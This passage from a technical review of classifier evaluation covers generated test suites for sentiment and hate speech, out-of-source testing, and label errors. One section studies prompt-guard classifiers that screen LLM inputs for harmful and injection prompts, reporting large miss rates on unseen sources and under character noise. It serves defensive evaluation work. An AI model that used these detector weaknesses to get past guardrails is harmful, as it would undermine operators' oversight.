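| Hateful | 0.911 | 0.765 |
| Non-hateful | 0.633 | 0.356 |
| Difference | 0.278 | 0.409 |

HateBERT gave HateCheck's sentences higher scores whether or not they were hateful. The difference in scores between hateful and non-hateful sentences is larger on the generated suite, so the count of 13 to 8 does not mean that GPT-3.5's cases are harder overall. A developer who used only HateCheck would conclude that HateBERT raises too many false alarms, while one who used only the generated suite would worry more about the hate it misses. Moving the threshold for calling a message hateful would reduce one problem and worsen the other.

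### Searching for mistakes

For the suites described so far, someone had to think of each functionality to test. AdaTest (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) has an LLM suggest kinds of test as well, but it still requires a lot of human work. In *SYNTHEVAL*, Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce that work by using an LLM to find the sentences a classifier had most likely got wrong.

For sentiment, they took five words from each of 100,000 sentences in IMDb reviews and had the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 continue the text. This produced 100,000 new sentences without labels. They then classified every sentence twice, once with the fine-tuned transformer they were testing and once with Llama 2, which had four worked examples in its prompt. If $\hat{y}$ is the label that the transformer considers most likely for sentence $x$, the disagreement is

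$$d(x) = \big|P_{\text{transformer}}(\hat{y}\mid x) - P_{\text{Llama}}(\hat{y}\mid x)\big|$$

Suppose the transformer gives "I was blown away by this film" a 95% probability of being negative and Llama gives it 5%. The disagreement is 0.90, which would put the sentence near the top of the list. People then examined the 10,000 sentences with the most disagreement, looking for recurring phrases. When they found a pattern, they wrote a template with a known label and filled its slots to produce hundreds or thousands of new cases.

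Zhao and colleagues tested a DistilBERT model fine-tuned on SST-2 and a large RoBERTa model fine-tuned on 15 sentiment datasets. The models scored 91.0% and 92.4% on SST-2's validation sentences, but their accuracy on individual templates varied widely.

| Example | Correct label | DistilBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This book is not awful." | positive | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| "I don't think this book is awful." | positive | 46.9% | 70.5% |
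| "I can't find anything awful to say about this book." | positive | 6.0% | 91.5% |
| "It isn't true that this book isn't nice." | positive | 0.0% | 76.9% |
| "There can't be any better book than this one." | positive | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| "I was blown away by this book." | positive | 0.0% | 98.8% |
| "I thought this book was awful. I was wrong." | positive | 2.8% | 10.2% |
| "I thought this book was nice. I was wrong." | negative | 44.8% | 57.3% |
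| "This book is a perfect little atrocity..." | negative | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Both models handle "not" directly before an adjective. DistilBERT fails most of the more roundabout negations, and RoBERTa gets most of them right. (Some of the labels are debatable, since a person who doesn't think a book is awful may not like it much either.)

Both models fail on revised opinions, in which "I was wrong" reverses the previous sentence without using a negation word. A different RoBERTa model, tested in the CheckList study, got most reversals of this kind right when an explicit "it wasn't" signalled them. Zhao and colleagues suggest that film critics revise good opinions more often than bad ones, so the training data may contain few examples of the reverse, which is harder for the models, but they did not count such examples.

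The toxicity tests used models fine-tuned on ToxiGen, a collection of hateful and harmless statements about minority groups written by GPT-3. Held-out accuracy was only 77.6% for RoBERTa and 67.7% for DistilBERT. In the template tests, RoBERTa mislabelled complaints such as "This book is awful" as toxic 91% of the time, and DistilBERT did so every time. RoBERTa correctly flagged every statement that people of some nationality deserve to die, but it also wrongly flagged 89% of the texts in which a rejection such as "That's wrong!" followed the statement.

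DistilBERT scored 88% on the same rejected statements, but it had also labelled 87% of the original statements non-toxic. As with SiftNinja's score on negated hate, DistilBERT probably scored high because it missed the threats.

Ranking sentences by disagreement can miss mistakes that the transformer and the LLM share, because sentences they both get wrong with similar confidence fall to the bottom of the list. It also wastes annotators' time on sentences that only the LLM gets wrong, which rise to the top. Llama 2 scored 93.0% on SST-2, hardly better than RoBERTa, so people had to decide which model was right. Newer LLMs are more accurate, but can be confident when wrong. Wang and Song found that MiniMax M3.1 Flash stated at least 90% confidence in 84% of its mistakes on HateCheck. If its probabilities followed the same pattern, its errors would rank high.

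Some failures also do not fit a template. The models often misclassified irony. DistilBERT, for example, labelled a sarcastic remark about Nicolas Cage's casting as praise. Zhao and colleagues could not turn irony into a fixed sentence with slots, so their suite has no test for it.

### Scores from tests chosen by failure

A suite built from a model's mistakes cannot estimate how often the model makes them. Suppose a classifier labels 95,000 of 100,000 generated sentences correctly, and the ranking puts 4,000 of its 5,000 mistakes among the top 10,000 sentences. Its accuracy on those 10,000 is 60%, although its accuracy on the whole collection is 95%. By Bayes' rule,

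$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{selected}) = \frac{P(\text{selected}\mid\text{correct})\,P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{selected})} = \frac{0.063\times 0.95}{0.10} \approx 0.60$$

A better ranking would lower this figure further even if the classifier stayed the same. In the extreme, if a suite kept only the sentences a classifier got wrong, any classifier would score zero, even one that made 100 mistakes in 100,000 sentences.

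SynthEval's templates avoid the extreme case because they generate new sentences. RoBERTa's 10.17% on "I thought this book was awful. I was wrong." is therefore a reasonable estimate of its accuracy on sentences of that form, and confirms that the original mistake was not a fluke. The figure does not measure how common such sentences are, so it can't be used to work out how much they lower overall accuracy. As with the CheckList failure rates, an average over all the templates would have no clear meaning.

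Selection can also distort comparisons between classifiers. If testers choose templates from DistilBERT's mistakes, another classifier with the same overall accuracy but different weaknesses will score higher. Zhao and colleagues searched for the mistakes of both their sentiment models, which makes the comparison between those two fairer. A logistic regression model added later would still have an advantage, because nobody had searched for its mistakes.

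A tester could estimate accuracy on the generated sentences by labelling a random sample of them before ranking, then use the ranked list to find faults. With a sample of 500 sentences and an accuracy of 95%, the standard error would be about one percentage point.

*AutoTestForge* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that four fine-tuned transformers failed 30.89% of its sentiment cases on average, compared with 8.88% of samples from three ordinary review datasets. It also reports average failure rates of 15.97% for CheckList and 17.75% for TestAug.

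In this system, an LLM writes templates and the software fills them in to make test cases. Five fine-tuned transformers then vote on each case. If all five agree with the intended label, the software discards the case as too easy. If three or four agree, it keeps the case, and if two or fewer agree, GPT-3.5 revises it. The software next swaps in related words, adds personal attributes such as religion, introduces typos, and applies edits designed to fool a classifier. Finally, the five models vote again, and the software discards every case they all get right.

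These rules guarantee a high failure rate. For every case in the final suite, the prediction of at least one of the five voting models must differ from the label, so the average failure rate of those five models cannot be below 20%, however good they are. This lower bound does not apply exactly to the four models that Xing and colleagues tested, but two of those four were also voting models, so the filter had used their mistakes to choose the cases. The comparison with ordinary datasets is therefore still unfair. The 30.89% shows that the procedure collects cases on which classifiers' predictions differ from the label, but not that the classifiers would fail on 31% of any kind of naturally occurring text.

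### Small edits to existing sentences

Another way to avoid choosing cases because a model fails them is to edit ordinary test data. In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to make 17 kinds of small change to randomly chosen test examples, which for sentiment came from SST-2. The changes include introducing spelling mistakes, making active verbs passive, adding a negation and rewriting the text in Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore.

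The researchers discarded any edit that changed more of the text than expected. Four annotators then checked each remaining sentence for fluency and the right kind of change. The pass rate ranged from 50% for replacing a simple word with one that has a prefix or suffix to 93% for casual style. In a separate stage, annotators labelled the edited sentences without seeing the original labels, and the researchers removed any that seemed neutral. This left about 100 cases per edit for each task. The human checks for four classification tasks cost €7,233.

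Relabelling matters most for negation. In the sentiment data, adding a negation changed the correct label only 53% of the time, so automatically reversing the label would have been wrong in nearly half of the cases.

Otmakhova and colleagues measure how often a model changes between right and wrong:

$$U = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|m_i-o_i|$$

For sentence $i$, $o_i$ is 1 if the model labels the original correctly and 0 if not, and $m_i$ is defined the same way for the edited version. The score $U$ counts improvements as well as new mistakes, so it is not an error rate. If a model labels 100 edited sentences and gets 15 wrong that it had got right, and 5 right that it had got wrong, $U$ is 20% but accuracy has fallen by only 10 points.

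The table gives $U$ for some of the sentiment edits. BERT, GPT-2 and T5 are small models fine-tuned on SST-2, and the others are LLMs not trained for the task.

| Edit | BERT | GPT-2 | T5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | Llama 3.1 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 22.9% | 20.8% | 25.0% | 16.7% | 17.7% | 15.6% | 16.7% | 17.7% |
| Added opinion word | 19.0% | 16.0% | 12.0% | 14.0% | 15.0% | 16.0% | 11.0% | 10.0% |
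| Singlish | 9.8% | 9.8% | 7.8% | 4.9% | 6.9% | 5.9% | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Active to passive | 9.0% | 10.0% | 9.0% | 4.0% | 10.0% | 3.0% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| Spelling | 4.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of all 17 | 6.5% | 7.6% | 5.3% | 4.2% | 8.0% | 4.8% | 3.6% | 4.4% |

Negation affects every model more than any other edit does, except Llama 3.1, which is affected slightly more by an added opinion word. Adding an opinion word to a sentence that already expresses an opinion can push the prediction the wrong way. Spelling mistakes, which testers often use because they are easy to generate, have little effect on most of these models.

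The LLMs did somewhat better than the fine-tuned models on negation, but the differences are uncertain. BERT's result corresponds to 22 changes in 96 sentences and GPT-5's to 16, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap widely. Telling GPT-5 that a sentence had been edited to contain a negation did not change its negation score. Claude 3.5 had the highest average of all eight models. All five LLMs now have successors, so these results are weak evidence about the best current models.

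These rankings apply only to sentiment. When BERT had to recognise names of people and places, its $U$ was 4.8% for negation but 25.1% for edits that introduced names and cultural references from less familiar regions. When the task was to detect contradictions in a dialogue, negation gave scores between 25% and 39% for all eight models. A team that copied its tests from another task could spend most of its effort on edits that have no effect.

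FLUKE's sentiment scores are much less extreme than SynthEval's, partly because Otmakhova and colleagues did not select sentences that models had already got wrong. They also made varied changes to real sentences, whereas SynthEval repeats one construction hundreds of times. Both projects show that fine-tuned transformers have trouble with negation, but FLUKE better indicates how often a typical added negation causes a problem.

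### Further training on the failures

If a transformer fails because its training data contained few revised opinions or double negatives, training it on more of them should help. Yang and colleagues tested this with models fine-tuned on SST-2. The models misclassified 5.7–10.0% of held-out sentences but failed 14.2–33.9% of a test sample drawn from CheckList and TestAug combined. The researchers then trained each model further on the remaining cases from one suite or the other.

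BERT's failure rate fell from 33.9% to 9.0% after training on CheckList's cases and to 8.3% after training on TestAug's. RoBERTa's fell from 14.2% to 3.7% and 1.6%, respectively. At least for BERT, the difference between the suites is small compared with the variation across five random splits, which had a standard deviation of 4.2 points in both conditions. The difference is therefore weak evidence that the generated cases made better training data.

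The large drop from either suite shows that the models can learn these patterns from examples. But the random split could put sentences from the same template in both the training and test data, so a model could improve by learning the template without getting better at handling negation in other sentences.

Jin and colleagues suspected that HateBERT missed generated messages because the hate was implicit, so they also tested a version fine-tuned on ToxiGen, which contains a lot of implicit hate. Macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the hateful and non-hateful classes, fell from 0.70 to 0.33. The new version labelled most messages non-hateful. If the filter removed the same share of hateful and non-hateful cases, about 37% of the remaining cases would be non-hateful, and a program that always answered "non-hateful" would score 0.27.

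After training on ToxiGen, the RoBERTa model that Zhao and colleagues tested called complaints about books toxic, so ToxiGen did not make every model too lenient. In both cases, a model trained on examples of implicit hate still made systematic mistakes on sentences from other sources. Anyone who adds generated cases to the training data should test the new model on sentences from a different source and check that its held-out accuracy has not fallen.

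## Classifiers tested on data sources absent from training

Anyone who writes test cases, or has an LLM write them, must first decide what to test. A developer can instead leave one or more whole sources of existing labelled data out of training, then test the classifier on them. Classifiers with nearly equal held-out accuracy can score very differently on these sources, as they did on Li and colleagues' generated reviews. Transformers don't always do better than classifiers based on word counts, and some of the most striking results come from test sets with serious flaws.

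### Movie reviews from a second source

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, trained classifiers on one collection of movie reviews and tested them on another, using SST-2 and IMDb. SST-2 has short extracts from professional critics' reviews, and IMDb has full-length reviews by ordinary viewers. The classifiers included a bag-of-words model, which represents a text by its word counts, and an LSTM, a recurrent network that starts from pretrained representations of single words.

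| Classifier | SST-2 test, trained on SST-2 | SST-2 test, trained on IMDb | IMDb test, trained on IMDb | IMDb test, trained on SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 80.6% | 78.3% | 85.9% | 73.9% |
| LSTM | 87.5% | 63.7% | 89.9% | 78.0% |
| BERT | 91.9% | 87.6% | 91.8% | 87.5% |
| RoBERTa | 95.6% | 91.0% | 94.3% | 92.8% |

When trained on IMDb, the LSTM was only 2 points less accurate than BERT on held-out IMDb reviews but 24 points less accurate on SST-2.

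A classifier may score lower on a new source because that source is harder for any classifier of its kind, or because the classifier learned patterns that work only in its training source. Comparing it with the same kind of classifier trained on the new source, using the same test set, separates the two causes. The bag-of-words model trained on IMDb scored 7.6 points lower on SST-2 than on IMDb. But a bag-of-words model trained on SST-2 scored only 80.6% there, just 2.3 points higher than the IMDb-trained model. The rest of the drop occurred because short extracts are hard for a model that counts words. On IMDb, the bag-of-words model trained on SST-2 scored 12.0 points lower than the one trained on IMDb. For BERT, training on the other source lowered the score by 4.3 points on both test sets.

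The size of the drop also depends on how different the sources are. Hendrycks and colleagues divided Yelp restaurant reviews by cuisine. A bag-of-words model trained on reviews of American restaurants lost 3 to 5 points of accuracy on the other cuisines, while BERT lost none. The bag-of-words model also lost no accuracy when it was trained on reviews of Chinese restaurants. On Amazon reviews, BERT generalized well from men's to women's clothing, but poorly from baby clothing to music.

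It is unclear why pretraining helps. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the variety of the pretraining text matters. The amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because the GloVe word representations were trained on about 840 billion tokens and BERT on about 3 billion, yet classifiers built on GloVe mostly lost more accuracy than those built on BERT.

The researchers also measured how confident the SST-2 classifiers were about texts that were not movie reviews, such as newsgroup posts about motorcycles and computer hardware. A classifier should be less confident about these than about movie reviews. Given one post and one movie extract, the bag-of-words model was more confident about the post 83% of the time, compared with 17% for BERT.

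### Malicious prompts from unseen sources

Misplaced confidence has practical consequences when a classifier protects another system. Companies that run LLMs often use a smaller classifier to block incoming prompts that ask for harmful content or try to make the LLM ignore its rules. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares classifiers for this task, using 43,523 prompts from nine public sources.

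The random split mixed prompts from all nine sources before dividing them into training and test sets. The source split used four sources for training and the other five for testing. A noisy version of the random split altered individual characters in the prompts.

The SVM and LightGBM used TF-IDF features and a few simple measurements, such as length and share of punctuation. DeBERTa is a relative of BERT, and Gemma-2B is a small LLM from Google. Mamba-130M is a neural network with a different design that reads a text in order and updates a running summary. In the table, recall is the share of malicious prompts that the classifier flags. The paper reports the number of benign prompts that Mamba let through, and the other classifiers' numbers are calculated from the published scores.

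| Classifier | Random split: F1 | Unseen sources: recall | Unseen sources: benign prompts passed (of 100) | Unseen sources: F1 | Character noise: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, word features | 0.964 | 0.270 | 93 | 0.424 | 0.910 |
| LightGBM | 0.968 | 0.260 | 97 | 0.412 | 0.948 |
| DeBERTa | 0.963 | 0.479 | about 81 | 0.645 | 0.684 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.974 | 0.665 | about 78 | 0.795 | 0.687 |
| Mamba-130M | 0.960 | 0.975 | 58 | 0.981 | 0.927 |
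| Always "malicious" | 0.697 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.985 | 0.697 |

On the random split, the SVM scored within a point of Gemma-2B at about one eightieth of the estimated cost per prompt. On unseen sources, the SVM missed 73% of the malicious prompts. Pretraining helped, but Gemma-2B still missed 34% and DeBERTa more than half.

### Confident errors

A common way to save money is to use a cheap classifier for the easy cases and pass the uncertain ones to a more expensive model. Majhi and colleagues built such a system with LightGBM and Mamba, passing a prompt to Mamba if LightGBM's probability that it was malicious lay between 0.35 and 0.65. On unseen sources this raised F1 only from 0.435 to 0.573, because most of LightGBM's mistakes had probabilities outside that range and so were not passed to Mamba.

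A classifier can be confidently wrong on a new source because its probabilities are based on the training sources. Suppose 5% of the training prompts without typical malicious wording were malicious. A well-calibrated classifier gives such prompts a 5% probability of being malicious. If 80% of such prompts in a new source are malicious, the classifier still gives them 5%, because their features are the same. Words that never occurred in training can't raise the probability, since TF-IDF software ignores them.

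Majhi and colleagues report that 2,307 of the 3,196 malicious prompts (72.2%) received benign labels confident enough to bypass Mamba. That figure appears to be too high, because it counts all the malicious prompts that the system missed when it ran without Mamba. Passing the uncertain prompts to Mamba recovered 397 of these, so by the researchers' own rule at most 1,910 (60% of the malicious prompts) can have been confident errors. That is still a large majority of the errors, and a company that reviewed only the uncertain cases would never see these confident ones.

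### A test set with almost no benign prompts

The source split's test set has 3,196 malicious prompts and 100 benign ones, so 97% of it is malicious. A program that flags everything has a recall of 1. Its precision, the share of flagged prompts that are malicious, is 0.970. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2\times 0.970\times 1}{0.970+1} = 0.985$$

This is higher than the F1 of every classifier in the table. Majhi and colleagues point out the problem themselves. Meta's PromptGuard, one of the ready-made classifiers they tested, scored 0.984 even though it flagged all 100 benign prompts.

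A program that flags everything scores only 50% on balanced accuracy, which weights the two classes equally. The SVM scores 60%, LightGBM 61%, DeBERTa about 64%, Gemma-2B about 72% and Mamba 78%. DeBERTa leads the SVM by 21 points of recall but only about 4 points of balanced accuracy, because DeBERTa also wrongly flags more benign prompts. With so few benign prompts, this 4-point difference could be chance, but Gemma-2B's lead of about 12 points over the SVM is too large to be chance.

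All 100 benign prompts also come from a single source, so even a precise false-alarm rate would apply only to similar prompts. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured how much the false-alarm rate depends on the choice of benign prompts. They set a detector's threshold to wrongly flag 5% of prompts from a curated collection of instructions. On prompts from real users, the same threshold wrongly flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on which LLM the detector was monitoring. They set the threshold using only 200 prompts, so chance could explain a rate of up to about 9%, but not rates of 11.6% or more.

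In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) tested classifiers on unseen sources with equal numbers of malicious and benign prompts. They trained on 694 prompts, far fewer than Majhi and colleagues used. On the main unseen test set, logistic regression with TF-IDF features had a macro F1 of 0.496, compared with 0.748 for RoBERTa and 0.753 for DeBERTa. These results agree with Hendrycks's and Majhi's results.

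The order reversed on another unseen test set, whose benign prompts deliberately contain suspicious-looking words. The TF-IDF classifier scored 0.808, higher than any of the transformers. Adding hand-written features for suspicious phrases had helped it on prompts from the training sources but lowered its score to 0.621 on this test set. A developer who tested on only one unseen source could therefore conclude that either family works better on new data, depending on the source.

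### Had Mamba already seen the unseen sources?

Mamba's score of 0.981 on unseen sources stands out, but the model had very probably seen those five sources in training, though the paper never says so outright. The appendices list the data for Mamba's second stage of training as "Jailbreak + Obfusc.", which appears to mean the random split and its noisy version. The random split's training set mixes all nine sources, and the researchers scored a single trained version of Mamba on all three test sets. Majhi and colleagues attribute the score to Mamba learning the intent behind a prompt rather than its wording, but exposure to the sources in training seems a simpler explanation.

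The classifier trained on the random split may also have seen many of the exact prompts in the source split's test set. Both splits come from the same collection, and about two thirds of it went into the random split's training set. Unless the researchers removed the overlap, that training set would include roughly two thirds of the source split's test prompts.

Other results in the appendices show how much this helps.

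| Classifier | F1 on the five sources, none in training | F1 on the same test prompts after training on the random split |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.412 | 0.991 |
| DeBERTa | 0.645 | 0.969 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.795 | 0.997 |

After training on the mixture, even LightGBM scored higher than Mamba, so Mamba's result is not evidence that its design generalises better to new sources. A fair test would require retraining Mamba on only the four permitted sources.

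LightGBM's 0.991 also shows that word-count features can work well on all five sources. The model scored low after training on four sources because of what those sources lacked. Similarly, Kaushik and colleagues found that an SVM could classify edited reviews once its training data included some.

### The reversal under character noise

On text with altered characters, LightGBM had an F1 of 0.948, while both transformers fell below 0.69. Majhi and colleagues present this as a reversal of the usual ranking, with LightGBM 26 points ahead of Gemma-2B.

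The comparison may not be fair, because LightGBM and the transformers may have been trained on different data. The appendices list a noisy training set and a separate decision threshold for noisy text, which suggests that the LightGBM model that scored 0.948 was trained on noisy prompts. A LightGBM model trained on clean prompts scored only 0.346 on the same test. The paper doesn't state which training data the transformers used. If they were trained on clean prompts, their scores of 0.68 and 0.69 should be compared with 0.346, and the transformers did better. If they were trained on noisy prompts, LightGBM did better and the reversal holds.

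The two transformers also failed in different ways, despite nearly equal F1 scores. DeBERTa flagged 86% of the malicious prompts but also about three quarters of the benign ones. Gemma-2B flagged 56% of the malicious prompts and about 7% of the benign ones. Both had slightly lower F1 scores than a program that flags every prompt would get, although Gemma-2B labelled 73% of the prompts correctly, compared with 53% for that program.

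Simple features plausibly have some advantage. LightGBM used sequences of three to five characters as well as whole words. If a reviewer types "wonderfl", the whole word is new, but "won", "ond", "nde", "der" and "erf" still match the correct spelling. The SVM with character features scored 0.933 on noisy text, compared with 0.910 for the SVM with word features. A transformer splits an altered word into pieces it may rarely have seen together.

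In an earlier study, *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) also found a reversal. Among the ten models they compared, pretrained transformers were less robust to noisy data than older models such as bag of words. The amount of noise probably matters, since the spelling mistakes that Otmakhova and colleagues introduced changed few of the transformers' predictions. Settling the question would require training each model family on clean text and testing it at several levels of noise, then repeating the experiment with noisy training text.

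### Leaving out each dataset in turn

A single source split depends on which sources the researcher happens to leave out. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation avoids that choice by leaving out each dataset once. If $\mathcal{D}$ is the whole collection, the score for dataset $D_i$ is

$$\text{LODO}_i = \text{Metric}\big(f_{\mathcal{D}\setminus D_i},\ D_i\big)$$

where $f_{\mathcal{D}\setminus D_i}$ is a classifier trained on everything except $D_i$. With 17 datasets, the researcher trains 17 classifiers.

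Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied this to malicious prompts, using about 105,000 from 18 datasets, two of which were similar enough to merge. Fomin ran each prompt through an LLM, Llama-3.1-8B, and trained logistic regressions on the numbers in its last layer, known as activations, rather than on word counts. These linear classifiers could therefore draw on what the LLM had learned in pretraining.

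The main measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. AUC was 0.997 on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but 0.912 when Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested the classifier on it. The classifier therefore misranked 3 in 1,000 pairs on familiar datasets and 88 in 1,000 on unfamiliar ones. The drop was similar for Gemma-3-27B and about twice as large for two small Qwen models.

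Part of the drop may come from how Fomin combined the results. The 0.912 was calculated by pooling scores from 17 separately trained classifiers, and a score of 0.3 from one may not mean the same as 0.3 from another. But accuracy also fell on individual datasets. The table covers the six datasets with official test sets.

| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset left out | Gap |
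|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 points |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 points |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 points |
| Enron emails | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 points |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 points |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 points |

Held-out accuracy poorly predicted the size of the gap. It was above 97% for Mosscap, Enron and SafeGuard, but accuracy fell by one point for one of them and by 17 and 20 points for the other two. The Deepset figure is imprecise because its official test set has only 116 prompts.

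Better features did not prevent confident errors. The threshold with the best F1 over all left-out datasets was 0.01, far below the usual 0.5, so many malicious prompts evidently received very low probabilities. The best threshold for individual datasets ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, so a developer could not fix the problem by choosing one new threshold in advance.

Fomin also left out whole categories of prompt. Accuracy on two collections of plainly harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, was 71.1% when only one was left out of training and 44.6% when both were. A classifier can therefore do well on a left-out dataset because a similar one remains in the training data. Majhi and colleagues left out both and three others at once, which is probably one reason they found much larger drops.

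Fomin's results also cast doubt on one of the scores that Majhi and colleagues report. In their tests, Llama Guard, a ready-made safety classifier from Meta, had an F1 of zero every time, which they attribute to its categories not covering attempts to override an LLM's instructions. But their unseen sources include AdvBench and HarmBench, and in Fomin's tests Llama Guard flagged 97.4% of the prompts from those two. Fomin used a larger version, but size alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

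### Can developers remove the shortcuts?

Fomin suspected that the classifiers were partly recognising which dataset a prompt came from. Eleven of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so any feature that identifies one of them also predicts the label. To check whether the datasets were recognisable, Fomin trained another classifier to name each prompt's dataset. It was right 89.1% of the time using the raw activations and 96.6% using features from a sparse autoencoder, compared with about 6% for guessing. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, few of them active for any one text, with each meant to match a recognisable concept.

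The gap still averaged 12.5 points on five datasets that contain a reasonable mixture of malicious and benign prompts, so one-sided datasets don't fully explain it.

To find individual shortcuts, Fomin compared each feature's weight in the full classifier, $w_j$, with its weight when dataset $i$ was missing from training, $w_j^{(-i)}$:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A value near 1 means that the feature's weight does not depend on any one dataset. One feature fell to 3% of its original weight when the Jayavibhav dataset was left out. Fomin counted features with a value below 0.5 as shortcuts, and 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features met that criterion. A stricter cut-off gave 7 and a looser one gave 28.

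Removing all 14 shortcuts lowered the average AUC on left-out datasets only from 0.867 to 0.866. Other features apparently carried the same information, so Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. The single shortcut that Eshuijs and colleagues planted was much easier to trace.

In a broader intervention, Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best distinguished the datasets, and average accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. The 1.75-point average drop combines large gains and losses, with one dataset gaining 21 points and another losing 34. The information that identifies a dataset seems to overlap with the information that identifies a malicious prompt, so removing one damages the other. Fomin tried seven remedies in total, including giving small datasets more weight, and the best raised accuracy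 by 0.7 points.

### Comparison with targeted tests

A data source left out of training can expose problems that nobody thought to test for. A tester writing cases about negation or sarcasm would probably not discover that a classifier relies on the formatting of one dataset. The source's texts also already exist, so the test avoids the blunt wording and limited variety of LLM-written cases.

Testing on a new data source gives little information about why a classifier fails. Two sources may differ in subject, length, formatting, the share of each label and the rules for assigning labels. BERT's 4-point loss between movie collections could come from any of these. The two sentences in a good targeted pair, such as "I love immigrants" and "I hate immigrants", differ in only one way.

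Testing on a left-out source can also miss a weakness on inputs that are rare in every source. CheckList's version of BERT got most sentences ending in "but it wasn't" wrong. If such sentences make up 1% of the reviews in both the old source and the new one, a classifier that fails them all loses one percentage point of accuracy on each, so comparing the two sources shows no drop.

Testing a functionality requires many independently written cases, but for estimating performance on new sources, the number of sources matters more than the number of texts. If Fomin's prompts were independent, the average accuracy on left-out datasets would have a standard error of about 0.1 points. But accuracy ranged from 43% to 99.6% across the 17 datasets, with a standard deviation of 16 points. Treating the datasets as the sample gives their average a standard error of about 4 points, and accuracy on an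 eighteenth dataset could easily be 20 points above or below that average.

On reviews, classifiers based on word counts usually lose more points than transformers in both designs, but the results for transformers differ. Li and colleagues' BERT lost nothing on cases an LLM had generated from reviews in the same collection, while Hendrycks and colleagues' BERT lost about 4 points on reviews from elsewhere. DeBERTa missed half of the malicious prompts from unseen sources. A high score on tests generated from a company's own reviews is therefore weak evidence that the classifier will work on reviews from another website.

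## Studies of the generated tests themselves: labels, realism and bias

High and low scores on generated tests can both mislead, because the tests themselves may be flawed. An LLM may mislabel a case, write sentences unlike those of real customers, or make the same mistakes as one of the classifiers under test.

### How wrong labels change a score

Suppose that a suite has two classes and a share $e$ of its labels is wrong. Suppose also that a classifier with true accuracy $a$ makes its mistakes independently of the label errors. Its prediction matches the recorded label if both are right or both are wrong, so its observed accuracy is

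$$a_{\text{obs}} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

In Jin and colleagues' filtered hate speech suite, crowd workers disagreed with 7.35% of the labels they checked. If the crowd workers were always right, $e$ would be 7.35% and a perfect classifier would score 92.65%. A classifier with a true accuracy of 90% would score 84.1%, and one that guessed at random would still score 50%. A tester who knows $e$ can work backwards:

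$$a = \frac{a_{\text{obs}} - e}{1-2e}$$

An observed score of 85% then corresponds to a true accuracy of 91%.

Label errors also multiply the measured accuracy difference between two classifiers by $1-2e$, which is 0.853 here. That reduction is tolerable, but it becomes much larger if the errors fall mainly on hard functionalities, where classifiers tend to differ most. Suppose easy cases make up 80% of the suite, and classifiers C and D both get 98% of them right. On the hard cases, C gets 90% right and D gets 60%. The table compares two ways of distributing the same number of wrong labels. If they all fall on the hard cases, 36.75% of the hard labels are wrong.

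| | True accuracy | Observed, errors spread evenly | Observed, errors all on hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, hard cases | 90.0% | 84.1% | 60.6% |
| D, hard cases | 60.0% | 58.5% | 52.7% |
| C, whole suite | 96.4% | 89.6% | 90.5% |
| D, whole suite | 90.4% | 84.5% | 88.9% |
| C's lead, whole suite | 6.0 points | 5.1 points | 1.6 points |

In the last column, C appears to fail two in five hard cases but actually fails one in ten. A tester might conclude that neither classifier can handle the functionality and pick the cheaper one.

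Label errors can easily cluster like this. If Otmakhova and colleagues had automatically reversed the sentiment label whenever they added a negation, a perfect classifier would have scored little better than a coin toss on those cases.

Hand-written suites can have the same fault. Luz de Araujo and Roth found that CheckList's suite for duplicate questions had the wrong label for a whole functionality. It labelled pairs such as "Is Rachel faithful to Christian?" and "Is Christian faithful to Rachel?" as duplicates, so a classifier that correctly told such questions apart would have failed every case. They also found tests that were impossible to fail. Some directional tests for sentiment fail a classifier only if an edit raises its confidence, but BERT's confidence was often already too high to rise.

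### Checking the labels

Human judgement is the usual standard for labels, but people disagree about what makes a case valid. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo write new versions of two reading-comprehension datasets. One task was to edit a passage so that a negation applied to something else. One member of the team judged 87% of a sample of these edits valid, while the language-processing researchers they recruited accepted only 65%. The recruits accepted a similar share of the human-written edits, 61%.

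Small samples can also make generated tests look more reliable than they are. After several rounds of rewriting the prompt, all 16 generated questions in one sample were valid, but in a larger sample of 100, only about 89% were. This difference is unsurprising, since a result of 16 out of 16 is compatible with a true rate as low as 79%.

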